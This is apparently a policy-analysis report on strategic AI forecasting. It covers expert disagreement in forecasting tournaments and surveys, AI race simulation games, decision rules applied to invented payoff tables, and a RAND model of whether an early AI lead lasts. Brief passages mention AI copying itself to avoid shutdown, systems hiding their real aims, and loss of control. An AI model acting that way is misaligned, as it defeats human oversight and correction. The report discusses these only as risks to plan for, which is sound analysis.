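Many participants who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the disagreement that remained, since each group could summarise the other's case accurately. FRI found the concerned group through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. It deliberately chose participants who disagreed strongly, so a more ordinary committee might converge further.

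The participants did learn what they disagreed about. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in most economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. For a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. But they differed enormously on timing, with the median concerned participant expecting AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045 and the median sceptic expecting it in 2450. For a government writing a ten-year strategy, that difference matters far more than the long-run agreement.

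They also searched for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. FRI expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes, even though people discuss them all the time. Planners who choose signposts for their prominence in public debate may therefore find that nobody changes their mind when one appears.

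Scholars in other fields rarely change sides either. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) collected responses from 29 participants in 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in psychology and economics. Few had given up their original theory, but many had learned more about when each side's theory held. One team found that a choice in its own analysis had caused part of the conflict. Most participants rated the resulting research above their usual work. These responses probably make the method look better than it is, because participants were judging their own projects and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

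None of this shows that structured argument makes forecasts more accurate. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 questions from its 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. A planner therefore cannot settle the dispute by siding with the group with the better record. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on long-range questions comes slowly, so it may be decades before anyone can score the forecasts that matter most.

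### Panels and surveys

FRI now runs a larger panel that measures opinions without asking opponents to persuade each other. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) introduced monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. The second wave, in August and September 2025, received responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

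The panel's main advantage is that it can repeat its questions. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it repeated a question from its first wave, a year earlier, for the first time. An official can use the repeated answers to see whether experts are moving towards or away from the sprint view. The panel also helps show how unusual a well-known figure's opinion is. Amodei has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reported that the panel's experts gave a catastrophe caused by AI a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050.

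The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed experts between April and June 2026 and received 362 responses, which Brandt and Segal reported in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Participants placed the world of 2035 on a scale from two or three actors able to build frontier AI to dozens. While 46% expected concentration and 54% diffusion, only 10% chose a position near the middle. The average would therefore describe a future that few of them expect, and a planner would do better to prepare for both a concentrated future and a diffuse one.

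The experts agreed much more about governance, with over 80% expecting AI rules in 2035 to be more fragmented than coherent. Their answers also suggest what would change their forecasts. More than 60% said a government takeover of a frontier laboratory would concentrate capabilities, and more than 65% said a major open-source release would spread them.

The question about concentration is similar to the questions about lasting leads and easy copying, but it measures something different. If only the United States and China could build frontier AI, capabilities would be highly concentrated, but neither country might have a decisive lead. The sample also affects the result. Respondents aged 65 or over were the largest age group, and only 32% of them expected concentration, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49. Of the respondents who gave a location, 84% were in North America and 3% were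 in East Asia and the Pacific.

### Strategy games

In a simulation game, people act on their expectations instead of only reporting them, as they would in a survey. Players of Intelligence Rising act as governments and technology companies developing advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all. An independent specialist questioned the three senior facilitators about what they had seen.

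Teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so there was seldom a single winner. Players regularly stole model weights or algorithms. When one bloc fell behind, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Good endings almost always required rivals to coordinate, although they struggled to trust each other and often cheated. The facilitators became more worried that an AI race could lead to war, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially under an agreement that protected the autonomy of Western states.

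These patterns are weak evidence of short leads and easy copying. The designers decided how fast research advances and how well theft works, and they wanted the game to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. The facilitators also relied on memory. The games are better evidence of how people behave once they believe they are in a race.

RAND used a game to find out which beliefs drive policy advice. In Predd, Chessen and Smith's *Infinite Potential* (2025), participants played senior American officials who learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announced that it had crossed what it called the AGI threshold and asked for government help. Over six runs, participants who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal procedures. Those more worried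 about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. The game could not show who was right, but it did show that the decision depended on whether participants believed in a first-mover advantage.

### Vague wording and shared error

Critics of this approach have good reason to distrust agreement, because experts can agree to the same sentence and mean different things by it. In the joint article, both sides thought it "possible" that AI would master a long list of benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, which someone could accept whether they put the probability at 10% or 80%. Their second agreement is largely a matter of definition, since systems that can do virtually everything people can would hardly be a normal technology. Brandt and Segal suspected that respondents to their survey split partly because they understood diffusion differently.

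Small differences in a question can also change the right answer. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a six-sided die that has a star on one side and may have one on three others. The chance that a star will come up is 1 in 6 if the roller counts only the side known to have one. The chance that a star *could* come up is 4 in 6. Two experts who gave these figures would seem to disagree even if they believed the same things about the die.

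Analysts can check whether an agreement is real by asking each side separately what the shared premise implies for a particular policy. If a sprinter and a marathoner both accept that "AI leadership matters" but one concludes that chip controls should be tighter and the other that they should be looser, they have agreed only on the wording.

Opposed experts can agree on a precisely worded premise and both be wrong. You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* recounts that both groups in FRI's 2022 tournament badly underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that then occurred. More recently, in the joint article, two camps that had argued for months about the pace of AI agreed that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Both were too cautious. Nine months after the article was published,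 *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) noted that language models could solve important open problems in mathematics.

Organisers can also produce agreement by choosing who takes part, as critics said happened with Team B, a panel of outside hawks that reviewed American intelligence on the Soviet Union in 1976. Some subjects are also harder to forecast. Nardo (2026) observed in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that forecasters of AI have done much better on technical progress than on politics and geopolitics. If so, planners should put less trust in an agreed premise about Chinese intentions than in one about computing power.

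Defenders reply that the list of disputes is useful even if the list of agreements proves wrong. The two sides in the joint article now know that much of their disagreement is about whether real-world bottlenecks will limit AI that improves itself. Kapoor and Narayanan have said they are more likely to be wrong about AI as a whole if such self-improvement happens, and the two sides are working together on measures that would show early which future is coming. The Forecasting Research Institute has put related questions to its panel, as *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes. Officials could also place the dispute on the progress axis of Sullivan and Feldman's matrix and see which policies depend on it.

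This reply is persuasive when the crux will resolve before the decision and could change it. The 2023 collaboration shows how often those conditions aren't met, since one of its best questions would take seven years to resolve and would close only a twentieth of the gap. But experts can agree on a policy without agreeing on a probability. On the earlier figures, the government should build its campus in stages if the chance of a slowdown in AI progress is above about 18%. Two advisers who put that chance at 25% and 70% should therefore both favor building in stages, while two at 10% and 25% should favor different policies even though their estimates are much closer.

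## How decision rules turn the same uncertainty into different choices

The 18% threshold for the campus applies if officials want the best result on average. An official who cared only about avoiding the worst outcome would ignore both advisers' percentages. The approaches described so far first diverge on how much weight an unlikely but grave future should get, which depends partly on the rule officials use to choose.

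Suppose officials can sprint, follow a marathon strategy, or hold back as a sceptic would. They consider three futures: the first country to reach AGI gains a decisive lead, advantage comes from diffusion, or progress plateaus. The scores below are invented, and higher is better for the United States.

| Invented scores | Decisive lead | Diffusion | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 70 | 40 | 10 |
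| Marathon | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| Hold back | 0 | 30 | 80 |

### Six rules

According to *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025), theorists agree that officials should first discard any policy if another does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. This eliminates none of the policies here, because each is the best in one future. Dominitz and Manski see no single best way to choose among the policies that remain, only reasonable ones.

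*Expected value*, a rule that dates to the 1700s, adds up a policy's scores across possible futures, weighting each score by that future's probability, so it requires a probability for every future. Officials who have no probabilities can use *equal weighting*, which treats every future on their list as equally likely. The mathematician Jacob Bernoulli first formulated the reasoning that someone with no grounds for thinking one event more likely than another should judge them equally probable.

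*Maximin*, which selects the policy whose worst score is highest, comes from *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) by the statistician Abraham Wald. Leonard Savage's review of the book, *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), criticised maximin's pessimism and suggested replacing it with *minimax regret*, which selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between a policy's score in some future and the best score available in that future. A sprint that ends in a plateau has a regret of 70, because it scores 10 and holding back would have scored 80.

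That same year, the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts. Under Hurwicz's rule, officials take a weighted average of a policy's worst and best scores, where the weight on the worst score, α, reflects how pessimistic they are. If α is 1, the rule is the same as maximin.

*Maxmin expected utility* is for people who can give a range of probabilities but not a single figure. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, started from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg in which one urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. People prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability explains this, because anyone who thought black less likely than red in the second urn should be happy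 to bet on red there. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggested that people consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility across the set. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet five conditions, including a preference for hedging, chooses as if by this rule.

In the formulas below, *u*(*a*, *s*) is the score of policy *a* in future *s*, *p*(*s*) is the probability of that future, *n* is the number of futures and *C* is the set of probabilities. Expected value uses a 20% chance of a decisive lead, while maxmin expected utility uses a range from 5% to 30%. Diffusion and a plateau split the remaining probability equally.

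| Rule | Formula for policy *a* | Sprint | Marathon | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*) | 34 | 58 | 44 |
| Equal weighting | (1/*n*) × Σ *u*(*a*, *s*) | 40 | 53.3 | 36.7 |
| Maximin | lowest *u*(*a*, *s*) | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Hurwicz, α = ½ | α × lowest *u* + (1 − α) × highest *u* | 40 | 55 | 40 |
| Minimax regret (lowest wins) | largest value of [best *u* in *s* − *u*(*a*, *s*)] | 70 | 40 | 70 |
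| Maxmin expected utility | lowest Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*) for any *p* in *C* | 27.3 | 54.5 | 38.5 |

All six rules favour the marathon. Under expected value, officials would switch to the sprint only if they thought the chance of a decisive lead, *p*, was above 50%. The sprint beats the marathon by 40 points if the lead is decisive and loses by 40 in either of the other futures, so it has the higher expected value only if 40*p* is greater than 40(1 − *p*).

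### Changing one column

Now suppose that China would take a decisive lead if the United States did not sprint, and that this would be a disaster. Marathon and hold back then both score −200 in the first future, and every other score stays the same.

Maximin now favours the sprint, whose worst score is 10, against −200 for the other two. Minimax regret also favours it, because the sprint's largest regret is still 70, while each alternative's is 270, the gap between 70 and −200. The sprint scores 270 points more than the marathon if the lead is decisive and still scores 40 fewer if it isn't. Officials who maximise expected value should therefore prefer the sprint if 270*p* exceeds 40(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the lead is decisive, so the threshold is 40 ÷ 310, or about 13%.

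That threshold applies only to the choice between sprint and marathon. If a plateau were the only alternative to a decisive lead, holding back would be best as long as the chance of a decisive lead was below about 21%.

A sprint can also fail. If it has a 50% chance of ending in the same disaster, its score in the first future becomes 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × (−200), or −65. It then beats the marathon by only 135 points in that future, so the threshold rises to 40 ÷ 175, or about 23%.

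| Version | Sprint, if the lead is decisive | Marathon, if the lead is decisive | Chance of a decisive lead above which sprint beats marathon | Better of the two at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 70 | 30 | 50% | Marathon |
| Rival's lead is a disaster | 70 | −200 | 13% | Sprint |
| Sprint may also fail | −65 | −200 | 23% | Marathon |

Three officials could all put the chance of a decisive lead at 20%, use the same decision rule, and still disagree about whether to sprint, because they disagree about how much harm a Chinese lead would do and whether an American sprint would prevent it. They might describe this as a dispute over whether the competition is a sprint or a marathon, even though their forecasts on that question are the same. Disputes about strategic axioms are often disputes about payoffs like this one, which more forecasting would not settle.

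The score of −200 also depends on the forecast that China would take the lead if the United States did not. If there were a 50% chance of that, and the marathon otherwise scored its original 30 points, its expected score would be −85. The threshold against a sprint that always works would then be about 21% instead of 13%.

### Objections to the rules

Expected value uses everything officials believe about the odds, but critics doubt those beliefs are precise enough to use. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *'We simply do not know'*, repeats an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist could probably give odds that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on them. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa reported a similar worry in *Individual Decision Making under Uncertainty*, a chapter of their 1957 book *Games and Decisions*. If people could forget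 their answers and answer the questions again, they might give quite different probabilities. An official who said 10% on Monday and 15% on Friday would switch from marathon to sprint in the second version of the table.

Sometimes every value in the range supports the same choice. In Sunstein's example, a regulation costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, so it is worth adopting whatever the probabilities are. But if officials put the probability of a decisive lead between 5% and 30%, that range doesn't settle their choice, because it includes both the 13% and the 23% thresholds.

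Very large payoffs cause another problem, because they can let a very small probability decide the choice. If a Chinese lead scored −2,000 instead of −200, the threshold in the second version would fall to about 2%, so someone could win the argument by persuading officials to multiply the harm by ten. A grave outcome deserves more weight than its probability alone suggests, but the estimate of its harm needs at least as much checking as the estimate of its probability.

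Maximin can be extremely cautious. Luce and Raiffa gave the example of one act that pays either 0 or 100 and another that pays 1 in both cases. Maximin selects the certain 1, and it would still do so if the 1 shrank to 0.00001 and the 100 grew to a million. Its critics accept such caution against an opponent who is trying to do harm, but nature is not such an opponent. (How far China is one depends on how it reacts to American policy.)

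The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin only for cases where the chooser cannot assign reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and would find the worst results of the alternatives almost impossible to accept. Stephen Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic. In the second version of the table, a supporter of the sprint could argue that a Chinese lead meets Rawls's third condition. But the second condition is hard to meet, since the marathon scores 40 points more than the sprint in both other futures, and most governments would care about losing that.

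The same rule can support the opposite policy. An article in Lawfare argues that policymakers should regulate AI on maximin grounds, because the technology poses a meaningful risk of catastrophe and they cannot wait until its costs and benefits are easier to quantify. Sunstein replies that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean giving up extraordinary gains in health, safety and income. He also notes that earlier writers applied maximin to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that those examples now look badly out of date.

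Hurwicz's rule is less extreme but ignores every score between the best and the worst. Luce and Raiffa imagined 100 possible states of the world. One act scores 0 in the first state and 1 in the other 99, while a second scores 1 in the first state and 0 in the rest. Hurwicz's rule treats them as equal. It also ties the marathon with holding back in the second version of the table, because both have a worst score of −200 and a best score of 80.

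Minimax regret avoids some of this pessimism. Adding 10 points to every policy's score in the plateau would not change any regrets, so it would not change the choice. The same addition could change a maximin choice, even though it gives no reason to prefer one policy over another. Climate researchers use the regret rule when they cannot agree on a model. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) builds 100 model structures from published work, derives candidate policies from them, and ranks the policies by their largest regret.

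The statistician Herman Chernoff raised three objections to the minimax regret rule, which Luce and Raiffa quote. First, nobody has shown that a fall in score from 11 to 9 causes the same regret as a fall from 5 to 3. Second, a tiny advantage in one future can outweigh a large one in another. Third, adding a policy that nobody would choose can change the choice among the others. He considered this last objection very serious, and the original scores can illustrate it. Suppose officials also consider a crash programme that scores 150 if the lead is decisive and −50 otherwise. Its largest regret is 130, so they reject it. But including it raises the regret of the other policies if the lead is decisive, to 80 for the sprint and 120 for the marathon. The sprint now has the smallest maximum regret, at 80, so officials choose it instead of the marathon. A lobbyist could therefore help the sprint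 by proposing a more extreme policy.

Minimax regret can also favour a mixture. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the economist Charles Manski showed that a planner who can split people between two treatments should do so under this rule, to limit both possible errors. If sprint and marathon were the only options in the second version, officials would put about 87% of the budget into the sprint, and their largest regret would be 35 points instead of 40. This assumes that 87% of the spending on a sprint brings 87% of its benefits. That may be true of medical treatment, but a country that spends slightly too little to reach AGI first might get no lead at all.

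Maxmin expected utility seems to suit a divided committee because members need to agree only on a range, but only the ends of that range then affect the choice. In the second version, officials judge the marathon by the highest chance of a decisive lead and the sprint by the lowest. If the range widens from 5%–10% to 5%–30%, the sprint still scores 27.3, but the marathon falls from 38.5 to −14.5. A single member who insists on 30% can therefore impose a sprint on colleagues who all say 10% or less.

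John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compared several of these rules against conditions that a reasonable rule might satisfy. Luce and Raiffa summarise his later results, in which no rule met every condition. The chosen policy can change under equal weighting if planners list the same future twice. It can change under maximin and Hurwicz's rule if every policy gets the same bonus in one future, and under minimax regret if planners add a policy.

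### Which futures are on the list

Planners can change the result of equal weighting without any new evidence by splitting one future into several. Suppose they divide the decisive-lead future into three, with the lead coming from self-improving AI in one, a disarming cyberattack in another and new weapons in the third. Each keeps the original future's scores. Three of the five futures now favour the sprint, which averages 52 points to the marathon's 44.

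Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proved that every plausible rule for choosing without probabilities has this problem, so it isn't a good reason to reject equal weighting in favor of another such rule. The proof uses three policies. Policy A scores 2 in the first future and 1 in the second, while policy B scores 1 and 2. With no reason to think either future more likely, a planner should be indifferent between them. Now split the second future into two identical ones, so that A scores 2, 1, 1 and B scores 1, 2, 2. If splitting makes no difference, the planner is still indifferent. Add policy C, which scores 2, 2, 1. C has the same scores as B in a different order, so the planner should be indifferent between B and C, and therefore between A and C. But C is better than A in one future and no worse in the others, so the planner should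 prefer C. At least one step must be rejected, and Gustafsson thinks it should be the assumption that splitting makes no difference.

Maximin has a related difficulty in the third version of the table. If officials average the sprint's success and failure, the sprint's worst score is −65 and maximin selects it. If they list success and failure as separate futures, every policy has a worst score of −200, so the policies tie.

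Adding a new future can matter even more. Suppose officials using the second version add one in which people lose control of hastily built AI, where the sprint scores −300 and the other policies score 0. Neither maximin nor minimax regret then selects the sprint. Removing the decisive lead from the list instead would also lead both rules to select the marathon. Under expected value, a future with a tiny probability has little effect unless its score is extreme, but under maximin any future on the list counts fully, however unlikely it is. So people who use maximin to avoid arguing about probabilities still have to argue about which futures are realistic enough to include, which is also a judgement about probability.

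### What information is worth

Officials can also spend money on finding out which future is coming. Under the original scores and equal weights, they would choose the marathon and expect 53.3 points. If they could learn the future from a perfectly reliable report, they would pick the best policy each time and score 70, 80 or 80, an average of 76.7. The difference, 23.3 points, is the value of perfect information and the most any study could be worth to them.

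Most studies answer a narrower question. Learning only whether a lead would be decisive is worth 13.3 points, and learning only whether progress will reach a plateau is worth 10. A test of the first question that is right 80% of the time is worth 5.3 points. If it is right less than two-thirds of the time, it is worth nothing, because officials would choose the marathon whatever the result. These figures assume that officials make the best use of what they learn. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that the value of information is an upper limit on what someone who interprets a signal badly can gain from it.

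*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) argues that the value of information also depends on the decision rule. Under maximin, perfect information would raise the guaranteed score from 30 to 70, so it is worth 40 points instead of 23.3. With these scores, a cautious government should therefore be willing to pay more for intelligence on Chinese laboratories than one that relies on averages.

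### When waiting pays

Information helps only if officials can still act on it. *Option value* is the extra value of a choice that leaves later choices open. Suppose officials use the second version of the table with equal weights. They begin with the marathon and learn a year later whether a lead would be decisive. Suppose also that they could not abandon a sprint if they began one now.

Sprinting now scores a total of 120 points across the three futures. Waiting scores 80 with diffusion and 50 in a plateau, for a total of 130, so a late sprint in the first future needs to score only −10 for waiting to break even. If *q* is the chance that a late sprint still works, its value is 70*q* − 200(1 − *q*), which is above −10 when *q* is greater than about 70%. Below that, the risk of losing the option to sprint is too high, and officials should sprint at once. Preparing a site and a power supply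 in advance, as Webster suggested, helps mainly because it raises *q*.

Small trials let decision-makers learn before they commit fully. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares a company that deploys AI across its business immediately with one that waits and one that pays for a limited pilot. A company that waits can see how far AI improves, but it doesn't learn how to use AI in its own work, as it would from a pilot. The paper also cites a warning that a staged decision is a real option only if the company has a credible right to go ahead later, a limit on its losses and a genuine decision still to make. A government building a data centre campus in stages therefore has a real option only if it would stop building after bad news.

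Waiting can also be the safer choice when the technology is hard to reverse. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, modelled a regulator and a company that learn about a technology by expanding it and by letting time pass. Expansion may commit them to something dangerous, while waiting delays the benefits. They found that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the company may expand in each period and revising the cap as evidence arrives. The model has no foreign rival, so the regulator cannot lose the lead by delaying. A country that fears a decisive Chinese lead would have to account for that risk, and its best speed would probably be higher.

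Learning later can be better than learning first, even for safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares an early pause for safety research with a later one of the same length. Knowledge gained early protects more of the later development, but some of it may be out of date by the time developers build stronger models. Stronger models may also make the research more productive. If research is equally productive at both times and the knowledge stays useful, the early pause is better.

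Officials who wait for experts to agree may wait the longest. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described this problem as an "evidence dilemma". If AI advances extremely fast and systems often hide their real aims, waiting until the danger is clear might leave too little time to prepare, but preparation is expensive and the danger may never appear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warned that experts may go on disagreeing until events settle the question. If they do, officials in the example above would learn nothing from the year's delay and would have chosen the marathon by default, with an average score of −23.

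## Whether an early lead in AI lasts

Whether an early lead lasts is the main point of disagreement between the sprint view and the marathon view, and there are good reasons for either answer. Knowledge tends to spread from leaders to followers, which narrows the gap, but a leader can also use its profits and its better AI to make the next improvement, which widens it. The outcome depends on which process is faster. Officials who wait a year for better evidence lose little if followers soon catch up, but they may lose the whole contest if an early lead grows by itself.

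### A model of leads that feed on themselves

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma uses a mathematical model to study whether an early lead in AI lasts. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can't realistically restore the balance in time to matter. The term refers to a country's resources and doesn't specify how the country would use them.

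The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them:

- *T*, technology: how good each bloc's AI is;
- *D*, deployment: how widely each economy uses AI;
- *H*, hardware: the chips, data centres and power available to run AI;
- *K*, other capital: factories, machines and buildings per person.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are level, and a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. Once any initial head start has faded, three of the gaps change each year as follows:

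| Gap | Yearly change |
|---|---|
| Technology | *p* × *T* + *β* × (*D* or *H*, whichever is smaller) |
| Deployment | *q* × *D* + *ρ* × *T* − *τ* × (any excess of *D* over *H*) |
| Hardware | *r* × *H* + *μ* × *Y* |

*Y*, the gap in income per person, equals 0.3 × *K* + 0.7 × (*T* + *D*). If hardware is scarce, *H* replaces *D*. The capital gap follows the income gap, either at once or over many years.

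Each gap would grow or shrink by itself at a rate of *p*, *q* or *r*. These rates are negative when followers imitate the leader, but *p* becomes positive if better AI speeds up AI research enough. The leader also learns from using AI (*β*), uses AI more as it improves (*ρ*), and spends some of its extra income on hardware (*μ*). A hardware shortage holds deployment back (*τ*).

When hardware is plentiful, the gaps grow if *β* × *ρ* is larger than *p* × *q*. Suppose the technology gap would halve every five years by itself and the deployment gap every four, so that *p* is −0.14, *q* is −0.17 and their product is 0.024. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, and the lead eventually halves about every 13 years. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the lead eventually doubles about every five years. A lead can therefore grow even though rivals eventually copy everything,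 as long as the leader learns from using AI faster than its knowledge leaks. Because *q* is always negative in Sytsma's simulations, a positive *p* makes the gaps grow whatever the other values are.

Sytsma distinguishes four cases, according to whether hardware limits deployment and how quickly investment responds to higher productivity.

| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast investment | Gaps grow if *β* × *ρ* > *p* × *q* | Gaps grow if *β* × *μ* > *p* × (*r* + *μ*) |
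| Slow investment | Same condition, but incomes diverge later | Depends on technology, hardware and capital together, with no short formula |

A chip shortage at first helps the follower by holding the leader back, but a richer leader can buy more of the scarce hardware, learn more from running it, and become richer still. If *p* is −0.14, *r* is −0.20 and *μ* is 0.05, this happens when *β* is above 0.42. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment gives the follower more time but doesn't affect whether the technology gap grows.

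### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

| Value | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | −0.30 to 0.50 | Ageing of research knowledge (low end), estimates for self-improving AI (high end) |
| *q* | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| *r* | −0.37 to −0.10 | Construction times for chip factories and data centres |
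| *β* and *ρ* | 0 to 1 each | No precedent |
| *μ* | 0.003 to 0.1 | AI infrastructure spending of 0.3% to 10% of GDP a year |
| *τ* | 0.1 to 0.9 | Chosen to run from mild to severe shortages |
| Output of an AI worker | 1 to 16 times a person's | Up to four times the hours and four times the efficiency |

The leader also started 3, 6, 12 or 24 months ahead in technology, deployment and hardware. The 24-month head start put it about seven times ahead in each.

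The gaps closed in about 21% of the runs. In another 28% they were on course to widen, but after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's. In the remaining 51%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two blocs started level, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to get that far ahead.

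A longer head start made dominance more extreme but not much more common, so its length mattered less than the sprint view might suggest. With fast investment, the share of runs with a 100-fold gap rose from 46% after a three-month head start to 62% after a 24-month one, but the share in which the gaps closed stayed near 20%.

Self-improving AI mattered far more. It was present (*p* was positive) in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the other 82, and learning from deployment alone drove two. Runs with self-improving AI took about ten years on average to reach that gap, and the others usually took longer.

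These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Five-eighths of the range for *p* is positive, so about 2,500 runs should have included self-improving AI, and the gaps must grow in all of them. About 78% of those runs reached a 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without self-improving AI, more than half converged and only about 5% reached a 100-fold gap. Someone who doubts that AI will improve itself could therefore accept the model and still expect a 100-fold gap in about 5% of runs instead of about half.

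The upper limit for *p* also assumes part of the answer, because it depends on how much of the leader's progress leaks to the follower. Sytsma started from estimates that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months and that automated research could make this four times as fast. He then assumed that half of software progress counts towards the quality of AI across the economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. That gives a limit of about 0.5, at which the technology gap doubles every 17 months. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.2. The model can therefore show what follows if knowledge leaks slowly, but not how fast it leaks.

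### Intervening late

Sytsma then took the runs that ended in a 100-fold gap and let the follower act once the leader's income was five times its own. Under what he calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to computing power and supply chains. Under ecosystem containment, it uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

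| Follower's policy | 100-fold gap avoided, with self-improving AI | 100-fold gap avoided, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Acting earlier helped, especially against self-improving AI. In that case, strong denial that began early enough avoided the 100-fold gap about a quarter of the time. Sytsma concluded that timing may matter more than force, and that a government waiting for proof may respond too late.

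The policies did poorly against self-improving AI partly because of how he defined them. Strong denial lowers *p* by 0.06, but *p* can be as high as 0.50, so it usually stays positive. A policy that stopped the leader's research would presumably do better, though it might require sabotage or war. The results without self-improving AI come from only about 80 runs.

Full-stack denial resembles American chip controls, but in the model the trailing bloc uses it against the leader. The figures are therefore more useful for estimating what China could do if the United States pulled far ahead than for judging how well the United States can protect its lead.

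### What the model leaves out

In the main version of Sytsma's model, AI can do any job a person can, so a bloc can add more AI without running short of human workers to complement it. In another version, AI replaces people imperfectly. A decisive advantage could still arise, but deploying AI would add less to income while human workers remained important, which would change when the advantage arose.

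He also assumed that AI works reliably and nobody loses control of it. A leader whose AI caused expensive accidents might lose its lead, as Jackson's scenarios suggest, or there might be no winner. The model omits most trade, alliances and political responses.

The model also favours the sprint view by assuming that the follower's ability to catch up doesn't increase as it falls further behind, although a country that is far behind usually has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, fewer leads would run away, and the gap would become very large but finite instead of growing forever.

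Finally, the assumption that one bloc starts ahead in everything may not fit the United States and China. Colin Kahl argued in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the competition is splitting into separate contests over models, computing infrastructure, global standards, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in another. He expected "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which American companies sell the most advanced services while Chinese companies spread cheaper technology abroad and build AI into machines.

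Sytsma's equations give this some support. Suppose the United States leads in technology by exactly as much as China leads in deployment, hardware is plentiful, and the technology and deployment equations have the same strengths. Each country's lead then erodes the other's and both gaps close, even with values that would let a single leader keep extending its lead. But if one lead is slightly larger, the country that holds it can eventually lead in both, so a divided contest may be only temporary.

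### How leads erode

Analysts who take the marathon view argue that using AI well takes longer than copying it. A hospital or factory has to reorganise its work around a new model, and a rival that obtains the same model has to reorganise too. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) therefore proposed a national strategy for an "AI diffusion marathon" rather than a sprint to AGI.

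This argument claims both that leads in models erode and that advantage comes from use. In Sytsma's model, the second claim could be true even if leads last, because a country that uses AI more may also learn more and earn more to reinvest. If so, the marathon could also produce a permanent winner, but more slowly.

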